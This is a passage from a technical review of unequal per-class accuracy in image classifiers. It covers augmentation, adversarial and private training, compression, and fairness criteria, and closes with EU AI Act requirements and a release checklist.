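
Crops clearly narrowed the gap on ImageNet, even though they lowered accuracy on "barn spider" and "academic gown" by 22 points each. The increases on the four smaller datasets are no larger than their standard deviations, so they are weak evidence of any change. Jiang and colleagues conclude that unequal accuracy is a general problem that augmentation can worsen but does not create.

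They also trained networks with random colour changes instead of crops. On CIFAR-100, these networks had a gap of 57.1 points and an average accuracy of about 62%, compared with 39.1 points and 75% for the networks trained with crops. An augmentation that does little to improve average accuracy can evidently also leave a large gap.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST with four networks per setting. Average accuracy rose with stronger crops and then fell, but the turning point differed between classes. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on "sandal" peaked at 99.4% when they cut 36% off each side length. Accuracy on "coat" had already begun to fall from 86% at a cut of 10%, and was near zero at 43%.

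Cutting 43% off both height and width leaves only 32% of the area. Every training picture in a run was cropped to the same size, whereas each run in the ImageNet experiments mixed small and large crops. The CIFAR-10 networks also had a low average accuracy, at most 76.4%, because Angelakis and Rass left out most other regularisation to isolate the effect of cropping. Their results confirm that classes tolerate cropping differently but do not show how much harm normal training does.

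With a Swin transformer, the steep fall in accuracy on "dress" began at a cut of 47%, compared with 40% for ResNet-50, and the fall on "coat" began at 30%, compared with 23%. The transformer's best average accuracy was slightly lower. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines class bias in methods that combine pictures and proposes a way to choose the least biased one.

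### Comparing two strengths

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that anyone who trains with strong augmentation also train a network with milder augmentation and compare the two networks' mistakes on each class. The comparison should include both false positives and false negatives. The following invented example, with 50 test pictures per class, shows why.

| Class | False negatives, mild crops | False negatives, strong crops | False positives, mild crops | False positives, strong crops |
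|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 10 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| car | 12 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

With stronger crops, accuracy falls from 80% to 68% on wheels but rises from 76% to 86% on cars. The false positives suggest that the problem is with the "car" class, and the confusion matrix can confirm that the missed wheels were labeled "car". False positives and false negatives for "car" total 20 with mild crops and 22 with strong ones, so under the rule above, cars would get milder crops. Someone who looked only at accuracy might stop cropping wheels instead.

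Six extra errors out of 50 could easily be chance in a single pair of networks, so the auditor should train several networks at each strength. Two strengths are enough to reveal a problem like the one with wheels. Mapping the whole range requires many more networks, although Angelakis and Rass reduced the number from 1,860 to 112 by training four at each of 28 crop sizes.

Before changing the crops, the auditor should look at the newly misclassified images, since some errors may only reflect a choice between two acceptable labels. If the errors are real, the developer will probably have to retrain the network from scratch. When Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the crops while training an already trained network for five more epochs, accuracy on the harmed classes fell from 53.9% to 53.4%.

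## Adversarial training, private training and compression

Developers sometimes change how they train a classifier to make it resist deliberate attacks, protect the privacy of people in the training data or fit on a phone. These changes usually lower overall accuracy, and less accurate classifiers tend to have wider gaps between classes, whatever the cause. If a change doubles the error rate on every class, a class with 2% errors goes to 4% and one with 15% goes to 30%. The gap widens from 13 to 26 points, although both error rates rose by the same factor.

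To test whether a method itself disproportionately harms accuracy on hard classes, researchers need to compare networks with the same overall accuracy, for example by stopping ordinary training early. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method also needs to compare accuracy with and without it, because users get the lower accuracy whatever its cause.

### Training against attacks

An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people hardly notice. Adversarial training defends against this by training the network on such altered pictures. At each step, the program looks for the small change δ that raises the loss *L* the most, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered picture:

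$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The limit ε is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under attack.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with both ordinary and adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two classes with the highest errors under ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

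| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between automobiles and cats from 9.5 to 28.7 points on unaltered images, and the gap was 48.4 points under attack. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern with a 56-layer ResNet, whose worst class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. "Cat" was the weakest class under attack.

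### Is the gap wider than lower accuracy would explain?

In Benz and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training also lowered overall accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 92.9% to 78.9%. The error rate on the worst class was 2.3 times the average after ordinary training and about 2.4 times the average after adversarial training, so errors grew by a similar factor on the worst class and overall. In Xu and colleagues' results, errors roughly tripled on both cats and automobiles.

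A rough comparison of networks with similar overall accuracy doesn't clearly show whether adversarial training makes accuracy more unequal across classes than ordinary training does. The ordinary network that Zhu and colleagues trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 had 77.9% accuracy overall and 62.5% on cats. Benz and colleagues' adversarially trained network had similar overall accuracy but only about 49% on its worst class. However, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports 81.5% overall and 67.6% on the worst class for a network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. That network is no more unequal than the ordinary one. Because these networks differ in design and training data, only a matched experiment could settle the question.

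For robust accuracy, the comparison with ordinary training is even harder to interpret. Under a full-strength attack, an ordinary network scores 0% on every class, so there is no gap between classes. In the 2025 study, adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's overall accuracy under a weaker, one-step attack from 18.6% to 56.7%, and its worst-class accuracy from 9.0% to 26.7%. The standard deviation between classes roughly doubled, from 8 to 16 percentage points, but fell from 44% to 28% of the average accuracy.

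The choice between absolute and relative measures also affects comparisons among robust networks. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 public CIFAR-10 networks on how large a change each class can withstand. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 networks and "dog" in the other four. The gap between the best and worst classes tended to be larger in more robust networks, and Shah and colleagues conclude that robustness and fairness are in tension. But they also report a Gini coefficient, which divides the differences between classes by the average score. Across the 17 networks in their table, this coefficient has a correlation of about −0.80 with the average score, so the more robust networks tended to be more equal relative to their own averages.

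### Why hard classes may lose more

Xu and colleagues use a theoretical model to examine whether the wider gap is just a result of lower average accuracy. In the model, the features of two classes follow bell-shaped distributions, one wide and one narrow. An attack moves every picture a distance ε towards the other class. The best border for attacked pictures is closer to the wide class's average than the best border for ordinary pictures, so the wide class loses accuracy even on unaltered pictures.

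The earlier one-dimensional example, with a narrow class around −1 and a wide one around +1, shows the size of this effect. With an attack of strength 0.5, the best border solves

$$2e^{-2(t+0.5)^2}=e^{-(t-0.5)^2/2}$$

which gives *t* ≈ 0.12, compared with −0.17 without an attack.

| Border | Error on the narrow class (%) | Error on the wide class (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 (best for unaltered pictures) | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
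| 0.12 (best under attack), unaltered pictures | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.12 (best under attack), attacked pictures | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 |

On unaltered pictures, the gap more than doubles, from 7.3 to 17.6 points, while the average error rises by only 1.6 points. Adversarial training can therefore widen the gap much more than it lowers average accuracy. But the theory also predicts that the easy class improves on unaltered pictures, and in Xu and colleagues' own experiment the error on automobiles rose from 1.8% to 6.1%, so moving one border is at most part of what happens in a real network.

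Benz and colleagues attribute the gap to the resemblance between cats and dogs, which is a simpler explanation, since a small change may be enough to turn one into the other. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) shows in its appendix that ordinarily trained networks also have weak classes when tested under attacks of various strengths, so adversarial training cannot be the original cause of the weakness. But the weakest class depends on the kind of disturbance. When Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 on pictures with natural corruptions such as frost or pixelation, the network usually did worse on dogs than on cats.

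### Focusing training on the worst class

Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, changed how often the network sees each class. Their baseline, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, had an average robust accuracy of 51.4% on CIFAR-10 but only 23.5% on its worst class. In their method, the program first draws a class and then a random picture from it. The probability of drawing class *k* is

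$$p_k=\frac{\gamma}{K}+(1-\gamma)\,q_k$$

where *K* is the number of classes and *q* is a distribution that the program learns during training. Whenever the network misclassifies a picture, the program raises *q* for its class. The increase is larger for classes it rarely draws, so that they are not overlooked. With ten classes and γ = 0.5, every class keeps a probability of at least 5%, and none can exceed 55%.

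Robust accuracy on the worst class rose to 32.0%, while the average fell only to 50.1%. On unaltered images, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.3% for the worst class and from 82.4% to 83.1% overall. Benz and colleagues had earlier increased the loss on classes with below-average accuracy, but this caused a larger drop in average robust accuracy, from 48.8% to 40.2%. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but much of the narrowing of the gap between classes came from lower accuracy on other classes.

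The gain varies between training runs. Over three runs with γ = 0.5, Pethick and colleagues report a mean worst-class accuracy of 30.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The gain also depends on when training stops. They normally kept the version of the network with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. When they chose by worst-class accuracy instead, standard adversarial training reached 28.6% on its worst class and their method reached 32.6%. Changing only this choice therefore gave standard adversarial training more than half of the original 8.5-point gain.

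Results were weaker on CIFAR-100, where worst-class accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 4% (four of the class's 100 test images) and average accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.2%. On unaltered images, worst-class accuracy rose from 6% to 25% with almost no drop in the average.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 study on soft labels compares many methods under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives the study's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

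| Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.4 | 16.8 |
| TRADES | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| FRL, by Xu and colleagues | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| DAFA | 48.1 | 29.0 |
| WAT | 46.0 | 29.5 |
| RSLAD | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| ABSLD, the study's own method | 50.3 | 31.0 |

FRL and *DAFA* (2024) adjust both the weight of each class in the loss and the strength of the attack used in training, while WAT adjusts only the weight. RSLAD and ABSLD train a small network to copy the probabilities of a larger robust one. ABSLD also divides the larger network's scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, and lowers it for hard classes. For scores of 2, 1 and −1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top probability from 0.71 to 0.88. This gives hard classes more definite labels, so the small network learns them more strongly.

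ABSLD gains 14.2 points on the worst class over standard adversarial training, but much of that comes from learning from a larger network. RSLAD is a fairer comparison because it also learns from a larger network but does not adjust the classes. ABSLD gains 5.5 points over RSLAD on the worst class and loses 1 point of average accuracy. Attacks still succeed on more than two-thirds of the pictures in ABSLD's worst class. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy over the worst tenth of classes is only 5.6%.

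Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* that giving more weight to classes that do badly in training has a limit, because the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not be the lowest on the test images. Reweighting can also increase this mismatch. They instead penalise the spectral norm of the confusion matrix with its diagonal set to zero. This norm grows with the errors but reflects the pattern of confusion across all classes, so the method does not have to identify a worst class.

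*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports larger gains in worst-class accuracy than earlier methods, with a small drop in average accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and finds that limiting how closely the network fits hard images improves robust accuracy in both groups.

### Clipping and noise

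A trained network can reveal information about individual training pictures. Differentially private training limits this by making the finished network depend very little on any one picture. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, describe the most common method, in which each training step changes the weights by

$$-\eta\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{C}\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)g_i+\frac{\sigma}{B}\,\xi\right]$$

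Here *gᵢ* is the gradient for picture *i*, *B* is the number of pictures in the step, and η is the learning rate. Each gradient determines how its picture would change the weights. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than *C*. The program then adds random noise ξ, scaled by σ, to hide what remains of each picture's influence.

Here ε measures how much the network may reveal about its training images, not attack strength, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 8, an attacker who has narrowed a training image down to 18 equally likely candidates can identify it at most half the time.

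Clipping could plausibly hurt hard classes. With *C* = 1, it leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged but shrinks one of length 4 to length 1. Images that the network gets badly wrong tend to have long gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most.

### Private and ordinary networks at equal accuracy

Several earlier studies found that private training widens accuracy gaps. Berrada and colleagues list gaps of about 2.5 to 20 percentage points reported on datasets of digits, faces and other pictures. Most of these studies looked at groups or classes with few training pictures, but one reported a gap of about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to difficult examples.

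Berrada and colleagues trained private networks on balanced CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and reached about 81% accuracy. These networks had larger accuracy gaps between classes than an ordinary network with 93% accuracy. But when they stopped training an ordinary network at about 80% accuracy, it did about as well as the private ones on "cat", the worst class. Throughout training, the private networks did at least as well on cats as ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy.

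This is good evidence that lower overall accuracy, rather than a special bias against hard classes, explains the gap on CIFAR-10, but it applies to networks whose weights Berrada and colleagues averaged over many training steps. Without averaging, class accuracies varied greatly among 50 private networks that differed only in their random seed. In some runs the network recognised only about 45% of cats, with a precision of about 82%, because it labelled too few images as cats. Class accuracies varied much less among ordinary networks stopped at the same overall accuracy. An auditor should therefore check the specific private network the developer plans to use, even if the average over many runs looks acceptable.

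The strength of the privacy protection can change how classes rank by accuracy. "Cat" was the worst class at every level tested, but "deer" did worse than "dog" below ε = 4 and better above it. In ordinary training, the ranking did not change as accuracy improved.

The earlier concerns are better supported when a class is rare. When Berrada and colleagues removed 90% of the cats from the training data, the private network never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%. With half of the cats left, private and ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy did about equally well on cats. Removing 90% of the automobiles also put private networks at a disadvantage, but removing half or three-quarters did not.

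### Smaller networks and smaller datasets

Developers compress a network by setting many of its weights to zero (pruning) or by storing the weights with fewer digits, often with little loss of overall accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that the losses were concentrated in a small subset of images and that some classes lost far more accuracy than average. They counted an image as affected when the most common answer from a group of pruned networks differed from that of a group of unpruned ones. Many of these images were unusual or had doubtful labels, so some of the apparent damage may be a switch from one acceptable answer to another.

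Their test for classes compares each class's change in accuracy with the overall change. This adjusts for the average loss but not for every effect of the networks' difference in overall accuracy. If pruning increased every class's errors by a fifth, a class with a 5% error rate would lose 1 percentage point of accuracy and one with a 40% error rate would lose 8. The test could flag the second class even though its errors grew in the same proportion. Comparing the pruned network with an unpruned one whose training was stopped at the same accuracy would show whether pruning harms hard classes more than ordinary undertraining does.

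Data pruning shortens training by leaving out images that seem to contribute little. It can make balanced data imbalanced, because a rule that scores images individually may remove many more from some classes than from others. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found in *DRoP* that existing methods can produce classifiers with very unequal class accuracies. They got better results on the worst classes by first setting how many images to keep in each class, with more for the hard classes, and then removing images at random within each class.

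## Deciding whether a class gap is unfair

A class gap that remains after the checks for chance and bad labels is a real weakness of the classifier, but it is unfair only if someone is treated worse than others without a good reason. Most ImageNet classes don't represent people, so to judge fairness, an auditor has to find out who is affected by errors on each class.

### Can "velvet" be wronged?

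Cui and colleagues justify applying the term "unfairness" to classes by calling it a growing concept. As one precedent, they cite federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and fairness can mean that the model works about equally well on every device. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) also extends a term from discrimination research to classes, using "disparate impact" for cases where a class or a subgroup has a far higher error rate than the rest.

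An obvious objection to calling a class gap unfair is that a class such as velvet has no interests and is no worse off when a network mistakes it for a cushion. Federated learning is a weak precedent because devices have owners, who get worse service if the model works badly on their devices, whereas the class "velvet" has no such owner.

Unequal accuracy is not unfair in itself. A gap between "velvet" and "ostrich" would not be unfair, for example, but the same gap could be unfair if the classes described people or if errors on them could injure people.

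### Classes that describe people

In medicine, a class is often a diagnosis, so the people in it are patients. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 in 1,000 moles were melanomas, a classifier that labelled every mole harmless would reach the same accuracy. Its recall would be 100% for people with harmless moles and 0% for people with cancer.

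Equal recall is not necessarily the right goal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have melanoma. A classifier with 90% recall on both classes misses 10 melanomas and sends 990 healthy patients for unnecessary examinations. A second, with 98% recall on melanoma and 80% on harmless moles, misses 2 melanomas but sends 1,980 healthy patients for examinations. Many patients would prefer the second despite its 18-point class gap, because a missed melanoma may go untreated, while a false alarm leads to an examination and some anxiety.

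CIFAR-100 has five classes of people, and some of them are among its hardest. Ko and colleagues trained 20 networks of each of six designs, averaged their predictions and listed the ten worst classes for each design. "Boy" and "girl" were among the ten worst for all six designs, "man" for five, "woman" for one and "baby" for none. Errors on CIFAR-100 hurt nobody, so whether this gap is unfair depends on how someone uses a classifier with the same weakness.

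One such use is estimating the make-up of a population. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, point out that marketers and social scientists do this by running face classifiers on photographs. Errors can lead them to over- or underestimate some groups, which may then affect policy. If a classifier labels boys "girl" more often than it labels girls "boy", a survey of equal numbers of boys and girls will undercount the boys, even if no boy ever learns he was mislabeled.

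Recall for a whole class can also hide differences between groups of people in it. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained a network on UTKFace, a public collection of face photographs. On Black faces, its recall was 55.0% for women and 92.5% for men. On East Asian faces, its recall was higher for women (88.2%) than for men (70.1%). Bahiru and colleagues conclude that female faces are misclassified more often, but their own figures show that this depends on race.

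The kind of mistake can matter more than how often it happens. Kärkkäinen and Joo mention that Google Photos labelled the faces of African Americans "gorilla". This error lowers accuracy no more than any other wrong label, but for the people in the pictures it was an insult with a racist history. Companies often respond to such incidents by removing the sensitive label. The classifier then has 0% recall on gorillas, so its worst-class accuracy falls to 0%, even though the change protects people from the insult.

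### Classes that decide who gets hurt

A driver-assistance system that misses a pedestrian may injure that pedestrian. If it misses a road sign, the consequences depend on the sign and on whether the driver has seen it. An auditor can combine the number of errors with their cost:

$$\text{harm}=\sum_k n_k\,(1-r_k)\,c_k$$

Here *n*ₖ is the number of times class *k* occurs, *r*ₖ is its recall and *c*ₖ is the average harm from missing it. Suppose a system meets 10,000 pedestrians and 10,000 signs, and that missing a pedestrian does 100 units of harm on average, while missing a sign does 1. With 98% recall on pedestrians and 90% on signs, the total harm is 20,000 units from missed pedestrians and 1,000 from missed signs. An auditor who looked only for the class with the lowest recall would work on the signs, even though about 95% of the harm comes from missed pedestrians.

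Such a gap is dangerous, but whether it is unfair is a separate question. It is arguably unfair because drivers get most of the benefit of the system, while pedestrians bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. The complaint would be weaker if missing a sign endangered only the driver who chose to buy the system.

Misclassification can hurt people even when the classes do not describe people. When an app labels a death cap mushroom as an edible species, the person who eats it is poisoned.

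### Objects, and the homes they are in

In a program that sorts holiday photographs, low recall on a class such as "velvet" is a reliability problem. The developer should disclose it and fix it if the trade-offs are reasonable. This practical argument for closing the gap, which Zhu and colleagues also make, is easier to defend without appealing to fairness.

Even so, an object classifier can be unfair to the people who own the objects. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of 117 kinds of household item from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the item. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for homes above $3,500, and about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia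 or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

Accuracy gaps arise within a class as well as between classes. Several systems gave related labels to soap in a dispenser in a British bathroom, but the systems mostly labeled a bar of soap in a home in Nepal as food. Items also appear in different places. For example, toothbrushes are found in other rooms when a home has no bathroom. Recall for "soap" averages over all these homes, so it would not reveal the differences between them.

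All six systems showed the same pattern, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Each income band had about 2,400 photographs, but they came from far fewer homes, and photographs from the same home are not independent. Labels explain some of the gap. In poorer homes, the label "refrigerator" sometimes referred to a pot used to keep things cool. The commercial systems date from February 2019, so current ones may perform differently.

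### What the standard group criteria can detect

Fairness researchers have several criteria for comparing groups of people. One of them, equalised odds, requires that a classifier's predictions do not depend on group among people with the same true class. For a gender classifier checked by race, women of every race must have the same chance of being labelled "woman", and men of every race must have the same chance of being labelled "man".

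A class gap is a comparison in which the group is the true class itself, so that *A* = *Y*. Two lines show what happens to the criteria:

$$P(\hat Y=i\mid Y=y,\,A=j)\ \text{ is defined only for } j=y$$

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid A=k)=P(\hat Y=k\mid Y=k)=r_k$$

When the groups are the classes themselves, every classifier trivially satisfies equalised odds, even one with 100% recall on ostriches and 16% on screens. The criterion compares groups among pictures with the same true class, and every picture whose true class is "cat" belongs to the group "cat", so there is no other group to compare. Equal accuracy across groups can still be used to compare classes, and it becomes equal recall across classes. Kärkkäinen and Joo use equalised odds to compare races but note that accuracy equality has to replace it when the groups are the genders that the classifier predicts.

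Statistical parity, another common criterion, requires every group to have the same chance of receiving a given answer. This makes no sense when the groups are classes, because the classifier would have to answer "cat" as often for trucks as for cats. Its per-class recalls would then add up to 1, so its mean recall on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would be 10%, the same as random guessing.

| Criterion | Requirement when the groups are the true classes | Can it detect a class gap? |
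|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | none | no |
| Equal accuracy | equal recall on every class | yes |
| Statistical parity | answers unrelated to the picture's class | no, it rules out any useful classifier |

Equalised odds compares groups only among examples with the same true label, so an auditor who enters the true label as the group in a fairness program may get a perfect but meaningless score. The criterion also does not detect class gaps when the group is race. A gender classifier with 70% recall on women of every race and 95% on men of every race satisfies equalised odds by race, but it misclassifies women far more often than men.

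Kärkkäinen and Joo measure how unequal accuracy is across groups by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of the highest group accuracy to the lowest. If each class is treated as a group, this measure is 1.83 for the ImageNet network with recalls from 16% to 100%. For the two CIFAR-10 networks whose ten recalls appear earlier, it is 0.38 with ordinary training and 0.25 with MR².

Equal recall across classes matches a recognised fairness criterion, which supports Cui and colleagues' terminology. But the criterion matters for groups of people because their members have a claim to equal treatment. Women have such a claim and velvet does not, although the algebra is the same for both classes.

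### Should the worst class decide?

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best, which for classifiers means the one with the highest worst-class accuracy. The rule has some appeal when classes are groups of people, because a classifier's high accuracy on harmless moles doesn't help people with melanoma.

Another argument for maximin applies to any class and rests on uncertainty about future costs. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) observe in *Class-Weighted Classification* that developers often do not know the right cost for each class, and that a classifier tuned for one set of costs may do badly under another. They therefore propose minimising the weighted error under the worst weighting in a chosen set. If the set includes every possible weighting, the worst one puts all the weight on the class with the highest error, so the method becomes maximin.

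When developers do have some idea of how harmful each kind of error is, maximin gives the wrong answer in cases like the pedestrians and the signs. Its defenders can reply that the developer should minimise the largest expected harm for any class, not the largest error rate. This requires putting a number on the harm from each kind of error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that doing so assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. However, weighting all errors equally also assigns them numbers, and those numbers are seldom right.

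When classes are ambiguous because their names are near-synonyms, such as "screen" and "monitor", maximin would direct all effort at a gap that nobody can close, unless the auditor merges the classes first. For other ambiguous classes, the auditor can compare the classifier with people who label the same pictures. But when a class describes people, ambiguity does not justify acting on a guess. If a tiny picture does not show whether a child is a boy or a girl, the system should be able to decline to answer.

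The third objection is levelling down, or reaching equality by making the good classes worse. Gap measures improve when this happens, but maximin does not, since lowering accuracy on automobiles does not raise accuracy on cats. Still, training for the worst class can substantially lower accuracy on the others, as the earlier example of two overlapping classes showed.

Xu and colleagues give a real example from Covertype, a dataset that describes seven forest types with numbers instead of images. Ordinary training of a simple linear classifier gave an average error of 32.8% and a worst-class error of 51.1%. Their best method for the worst class lowered its error to 49.1% but raised the average error to 39.8%. Average accuracy therefore fell by 7 points while worst-class accuracy rose by 2, and accuracy on the classes that had done well fell towards that of the worst. Covertype's class sizes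 are very unequal, so the trade-off may be different on balanced data.

Developers can sometimes make accuracy more equal across classes without lowering it for any class. Zhu and colleagues' MR², for example, raised recall on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. When the only way to help one class is to harm another, the developer needs a reason to favour the first. If both classes are kinds of object, lower accuracy alone is not a sufficient reason.

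Xu and colleagues also offer a compromise, a measure that limits how much weight any class can get. On balanced data, it is the average error over the worst share α of the classes. It equals the ordinary average error when α = 1 and the error on the worst class when α = 1/*K*. For the ten CIFAR-10 recalls, α = 0.3 gives 32.3%, the average error on cats, birds and dogs. This gives weak classes extra weight without letting one hopeless class determine the score.

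### When the mix of classes changes

Even a gap that is unfair to nobody can make a classifier much worse in use than in testing. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives a common view, that balanced labels make accuracy interpretable without major correction for class imbalance. This is true of the test set, but few users see ten classes equally often. Accuracy in use is

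$$\text{accuracy in use}=\sum_k \pi_k\,r_k$$

where πₖ is the share of pictures that belong to class *k*. Suppose someone uses a CIFAR-10 classifier on a stream of half cats, a quarter birds and a quarter dogs. For the ordinarily trained network with 77.9% average accuracy, the result is

$$0.5\times62.5+0.25\times70.1+0.25\times70.5\approx66.4\%$$

The next table adds the MR² network and the baseline network from *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026), which studies a method that trains each layer separately. The baseline's recall is 78.7% for cats, 88.2% for birds and 84.3% for dogs.

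| Pictures in use | Ordinary training (%) | MR² (%) | Forward-forward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten classes equally | 77.9 | 81.9 | 91.2 |
| half cats, a quarter birds, a quarter dogs | 66.4 | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| half automobiles, a quarter trucks, a quarter ships | 88.9 | 90.2 | 95.7 |
| only cats | 62.5 | 71.6 | 78.7 |

The forward-forward network loses less accuracy on the animals than the ordinarily trained one (8.7 percentage points against 11.5). But its error rate on the animals is still 17.5%, about twice the 8.8% a user might have planned for.

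The last row shows the lowest accuracy that any mix of classes can produce. Worst-class accuracy is therefore a guaranteed minimum for a developer who does not know the mix, which is a good reason to report it even when every class is a kind of object.

The guarantee holds only if recall on each class is the same in use as in testing, and a change in the pictures can alter recall. When Benz and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, their network labelled many pictures of other classes "frog". Recall on frogs was very high, but the "frog" label had become much less reliable.

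### Counting zebras

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, show both problems. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Britain in which ecologists tried an existing classifier of UK mammals on their own photographs and found it substantially less accurate than expected. Networks often learn the background along with the animal, so their accuracy can fall at a new site even on species they were trained on.

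Hockerts and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 17 kinds of animal photographed in Kenya, with 700 training pictures of each. They tested the networks on about 10,000 expert-labelled pictures, and recall still differed between species. Networks that had not first been trained on ImageNet generally had poor recall for the dikdik (a small antelope) and the helmeted guineafowl. The guineafowl was also the species that human volunteers identified least accurately.

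With balanced training, the networks mistook Grévy's zebra for the plains zebra and the plains zebra for Grévy's at similar rates. When they were trained on all the available pictures, which included many more of common species than of rare ones, they tended to mistake the rarer Grévy's zebra for the plains zebra but not the reverse. The volunteers showed the same pattern.

Similar error rates can still produce a wrong count. Suppose cameras photograph 950 plains zebras and 50 Grévy's zebras, and the network mislabels 4% of each species as the other. It will label 86 animals "Grévy's zebra", of which 38 are plains zebras, so the count is 72% too high. If it instead mislabels 20% of the Grévy's zebras and none of the plains zebras, it will count 40, which is 20% too low. The network with no class gap makes the larger counting error, which could hide a decline in the rarer species.

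### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires accuracy only from high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use to state the accuracy levels and metrics. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

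The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical documentation to include the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends the system to be used. Neither this passage nor Article 15 mentions accuracy by output class. The text does not specify whether patients with melanoma are such a group.

The Act does not prescribe a metric or a threshold either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the provider must choose and justify the metrics. They describe separate figures for each class as one way to keep results on a common class from hiding errors on a rare one.

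A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation when they wrote. They expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave providers the hard choices about which errors are acceptable. Two technical reports on specific tasks, one of them computer vision, were also in preparation.

### Questions to answer before release

1. **Who bears the cost of each error?** The developer should answer this for pictures of a class that the classifier misses and for pictures that wrongly get its label.
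2. **Does any class describe people?** If so, the auditor should report its recall and precision, and break them down by attributes such as race and age where the data allow.
3. **Which confusions are unacceptable even if they are rare?** The auditor should search the confusion matrix for them individually, because no average will reveal them.
4. **How often will each class occur in use?** The developer should recalculate accuracy and precision for the expected mix and for the worst plausible one.
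5. **Do the test pictures resemble those in use?** Cameras, weather, countries and household incomes can all change recall within a class.
6. **How well do people do on the worst classes?** If they also fail on the same pictures, the developer may need better pictures or merged classes instead of a better network.
7. **What happens when the classifier is unsure?** It could decline to answer or pass the picture to a person, provided that someone has the time to check it.
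8. **What result would stop the release?** The developer should set a minimum recall for each class that matters before seeing the test results.

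## Reducing the gap

An engineer can start narrowing a class gap with general improvements to training, which tend to raise accuracy on both easy and hard classes. The next option is to use methods that deliberately favour the hard classes, but many of these only move errors from one class to another.

### Better pretraining

Pretraining gives a network useful features before it is trained on any labels. In masked-image pretraining, the program hides many patches of each picture and the network learns to fill them in. The developer then trains the network on labelled pictures as usual, a step called fine-tuning.

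Cui and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer, ViT-B, in this way and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent on each third of ImageNet's classes. GPaCo is a training method that also pulls the features of similar pictures together.

| ViT-B on ImageNet | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
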